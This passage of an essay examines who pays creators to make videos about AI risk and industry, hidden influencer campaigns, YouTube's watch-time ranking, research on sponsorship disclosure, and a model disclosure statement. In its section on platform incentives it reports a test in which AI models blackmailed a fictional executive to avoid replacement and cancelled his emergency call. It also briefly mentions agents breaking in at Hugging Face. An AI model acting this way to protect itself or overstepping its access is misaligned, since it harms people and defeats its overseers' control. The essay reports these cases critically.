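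Frame's co-founder Akshyae Singh reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026) that the first 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated 7 million views. Sixty percent of the fellows, or six or seven people, later received money or contracts from groups including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. One fellow's fundraising page on Manifund lists ControlAI as a partner of the fellowship. The first group included Selle, whose French videos Open Philanthropy had funded.

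The field appears small enough that a creator may depend on the same few funders for training, introductions and the next job. That dependence can affect what creators publish even if no funder gives an order. A fellow who hopes for a ControlAI contract, for example, has a reason not to publish a video arguing that its campaign is mistaken. Singh now plans to place promising fellows inside AI safety organisations to "amplify" the organisations' messages, which would bring the fellows' work closer to public relations.

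The field is also trying to reach people who would never watch an explainer. Frame's second group of fellows includes a reality television producer who plans a show called *10 Humans vs AI*, according to *Meet the Fellows*. In July 2026, nearly 60 creators spent a month in Berkeley at a bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* reports. MIRI paid part of the cost. Participants lived there rent-free as long as they posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day. The videos could be about anything, as long as they weren't carelessly misinformed or needlessly cruel. These terms leave creators freer than Frame's do, although guests such as Yudkowsky spoke to them throughout the month.

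### AI companies and their political allies

Technology companies pay much more for a single creator. *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (Plunkett, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft and Google have paid creators between $400,000 and $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. The top figure would fund the Future of Life Institute's accelerator for half a year. CNBC relied on one unnamed person familiar with the deals, so the range may not be typical. Megan Lieu, a business influencer, said her biggest sponsorship had come from Anthropic. She did not say how much it paid, but her largest contracts are usually around $30,000.

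Most of these deals promote products, and a creator who shows her followers how to plan a holiday with a chatbot isn't making a claim about extinction. But a creator with a large contract from an AI company has an obvious reason to avoid criticising it. Videos that show only useful, friendly AI also frame the viewer as a customer and AI as posing no problem to solve.

Build American AI is a nonprofit that pays for political messages. It is connected to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes many AI rules. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a Wired investigation into the nonprofit's campaign. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. In the second, marketing agencies offered some creators thousands of dollars per video to warn that Chinese AI endangered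 American jobs, data and security. The agencies suggested scripts that creators could deliver while cooking or looking after children.

Some creators accepted and others refused, saying they were uncomfortable with the focus on China. Some posts carried an advertising label but did not make clear who had paid for them. A viewer could therefore know that a video about a mother's morning routine was sponsored without learning that the sponsor was part of a campaign against AI regulation.

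A larger operation may have disclosed even less. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concludes that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Most posts gave no sign of payment, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

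The evidence for payment is indirect. Many of the influencers' shortened links passed through the same tracking address before reaching the promoted articles, and several features connect that address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and other actions. Model Republic found more than 8,000 posts with such links. Most of the posts were not about AI, but at least two dozen campaigns were. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. The links make payment likely but don't show who ordered each campaign, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

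Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* leaves "likely" out of its headline, but the article includes it and says there is no conclusive link to Nvidia. It also notes that OpenAI has distanced itself from Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports. Model Republic also has a side in the dispute, because it belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on AI safety. However, it published its data, so others can check the links.

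These examples don't show that only one side is honest. The best-documented hidden payments promote the industry, but investigators who care about AI safety went looking for those, and nobody seems to have searched AI safety creators' posts in the same way.

### How a platform rewards a frame

A sponsor can pay for a video, but people still have to click on it and keep watching. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, explained that ranking videos by clicks alone tended to promote misleading ones that people soon abandoned. YouTube's system instead estimated how long someone would watch if it showed them a video:

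> expected minutes per showing = share of people who click × average minutes they watch

Suppose 3 percent of people shown a title with "blackmail" in it click and watch for an average of six minutes, which gives 0.18 minutes per showing. If 6 percent click on a title with "murder" and watch for five minutes, the result is 0.30. A system that ranks videos by watch time per showing would favor the second title, even though its viewers leave earlier on average, perhaps because the video didn't quite match the title. YouTube has changed its system since 2016 and also uses other signals, such as viewer surveys, so this is only a simplified picture of why one word can matter.

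The best-known example is Drew Spartz's video about an Anthropic test, which took off after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". His description matches *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers gave AI models control of email at a fictional company. In the main test, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and many models threatened to reveal the affair. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and a model could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

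So Spartz did not invent the detail. A person who knowingly cancelled that call to save his job could well face a murder charge. But the executive was fictional, and Anthropic's researchers called the scenario extremely contrived and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. A title that mentions murder or blackmail without mentioning a simulation will make some people think a machine really tried to kill or blackmail somebody. Adding the word "simulated" would have fixed either title, though it would probably have reduced clicks.

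Broader evidence suggests that negative words attract readers. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), by Claire Robertson and colleagues, analysed thousands of experiments in which the website Upworthy showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the share who clicked by 2.3 percent in relative terms, for example from 1.00 percent to about 1.02 percent. Words expressing sadness increased clicks, while words expressing fear slightly reduced them. The platform's reward for alarm may therefore be smaller and less consistent than creators believe, and the jump Spartz described must also have had other causes.

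Creators also learn from each other's results, so a way of presenting AI risk can spread without any funder asking for it. Frame's fellows averaged about 27,000 views per item (7 million ÷ 260), but one of them, Mateus De Sousa, went from 20,000 to 200,000 views per video. Other creators can see which titles drew more views and copy them. Spartz has moved from industry news to stories about how AI could take over the world, because stories appeal to what he calls "the most primal caveman emotion".

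### Whether sponsorship costs trust

Most research on disclosure concerns advertisements for products. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (2020), by Martin Eisend and colleagues, combined dozens of studies. It found that people who learned that content was sponsored were more likely to recognise it as persuasion and resist it, and thought less of the brand and the source. A creator who discloses a payment is therefore likely to lose some trust, at least for that video.

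An experiment on American doctors shows how strong this reaction can be. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials and varied both the quality of the trial and its stated funding. The 269 doctors who replied trusted a trial less, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, if a drug company was named as the funder. This was true of rigorous trials as well as weak ones. Viewers may likewise trust a careful AI video less if it has a sponsor.

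Disclosure can also give people too little protection. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures, perhaps because they felt the warning freed them to exaggerate. People who heard the disclosure allowed for some exaggeration but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of people who heard no disclosure. Similarly, a ControlAI logo at the start of a video could make its writers less careful, and viewers might not be sceptical enough to compensate.

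There seems to be no comparable experiment in which people watch the same AI explainer with and without a named sponsor. The effect probably depends on the sponsor. An AI company has a clear financial motive to pay for a reassuring video, while a nonprofit that pays for a frightening one gains influence and donations. Some viewers may also see the nonprofit's support as a sign that the presenter cares about the subject.

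Surveys about trust in the media are too general to settle the matter. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, American adults under 30 were almost as likely to trust information from social media (52 percent) as from national news organisations (56 percent). Older adults trusted national news much more than social media. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025), which covers 48 countries and territories, found that 47 percent of people saw online influencers as a major source of false or misleading information, the same share as for national politicians. Neither survey asked about science channels on YouTube, and the two results are compatible, since someone may distrust influencers as a group but believe one she has watched for ten years.

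Other things can damage that personal trust more easily than money does. In July 2026 Hank Green said "I appreciate the pushback" in a video, and some viewers took the phrase as a sign that a chatbot had written his script. He apologised publicly. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) treats the line as AI text he read out by accident. According to Scientific American, Green said AI had not written that line, but he was worried by how heavily he had relied on it earlier in the process. Viewers were upset because they had thought they were hearing Green's own words. A sponsored script raises the same doubt, since the audience can't tell which sentences are the presenter's and which the sponsor asked for.

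### What a payment says about a claim

People on both sides of the AI debate dismiss each other because of who funds them. Critics of extinction warnings point to ControlAI's funding of SciShow, and critics of the industry point to its super PACs. Rejecting every source with such funding would mean ignoring nearly everyone who makes popular videos about AI policy.

Payment changes how strongly a presenter's opinion counts as evidence. Suppose an independent presenter would call AI an extinction risk 80 percent of the time if the evidence for it were strong, and 20 percent of the time if it were weak. Hearing her say so should multiply a viewer's odds that the evidence is strong by four (80 ÷ 20). A viewer who thought strong and weak evidence equally likely should then be 80 percent confident that it is strong. If sponsorship raised her rates to 90 and 60 percent, the multiplier would fall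 to 1.5, and the viewer should be only 60 percent confident. If she would say it for money whatever the evidence, the viewer should stay at 50 percent.

Even in that extreme case, the payment gives him no reason to go below 50, because making her opinion worthless doesn't make the claim false. The payment also has no effect on evidence that viewers can check for themselves, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened whether or not ControlAI paid for the video that describes it.

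Sponsorship can skew the videos as a whole even if every creator is sincere. Green has said he leans towards thinking it silly to expect AI to kill us, so ControlAI's money evidently did not buy his opinion. But the Future of Life Institute looks for creators who already want to raise awareness of AI risk, and Build American AI looks for ones willing to praise American AI. Each can find sincere creators and help them reach a much larger audience than equally sincere creators without a sponsor. Viewers will not notice this skew by judging each presenter's honesty, because the money affected which presenters they saw.

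Viewers have a reason to want to know about a payment even if the claim is true and the creator is independent. A channel that sends viewers to a sponsor's campaign lends the sponsor its reputation, and those viewers may later give the sponsor their email addresses, time or money. If the sponsor then does something they dislike, they may also blame the channel.

### What adequate disclosure would contain

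The Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising in the United States, tells influencers to disclose any payment or other connection that could affect how people judge an endorsement. For a video, the disclosure should be in the video itself, not only in the description. The agency's guidance mainly concerns products, and it is less clear how far the guidance applies to a paid video that argues for a law. YouTube also asks creators to declare paid promotions, and then shows a short label at the start of the video. Viewers can see from the label that somebody paid, but not who paid or what they wanted.

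In an adequate disclosure about AI, the presenter would answer those questions in their own voice. Here is an example for an episode with a fictional sponsor.

> The Alder Trust paid for this episode. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, and it gets most of its money from one investor in AI companies. It suggested the subject and read the script, but we made the final decisions. I think extinction is less likely than the Trust does. The link below goes to its campaign.

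This takes less than half a minute to say. It identifies the sponsor and who funds it, which the label on a Build American AI video may not. It explains what the sponsor wants and what control the sponsor had. The sentence about the presenter's own view would have been useful in SciShow's episode, because Green is more sceptical than the group that paid for it.

The description could give details that would slow the video down, such as the amount, the contract's rules on editing, and any experts or sources with ties to the sponsor. Kurzgesagt could add a disclosure line to each video that Open Philanthropy's money supported. Frame's fellows could say on their channels who paid for their housing and whether a quota applied, since labels on individual videos don't cover that kind of support. Industry influencers should meet the same standard, and those on X could start by disclosing that they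 earn money from clicks.
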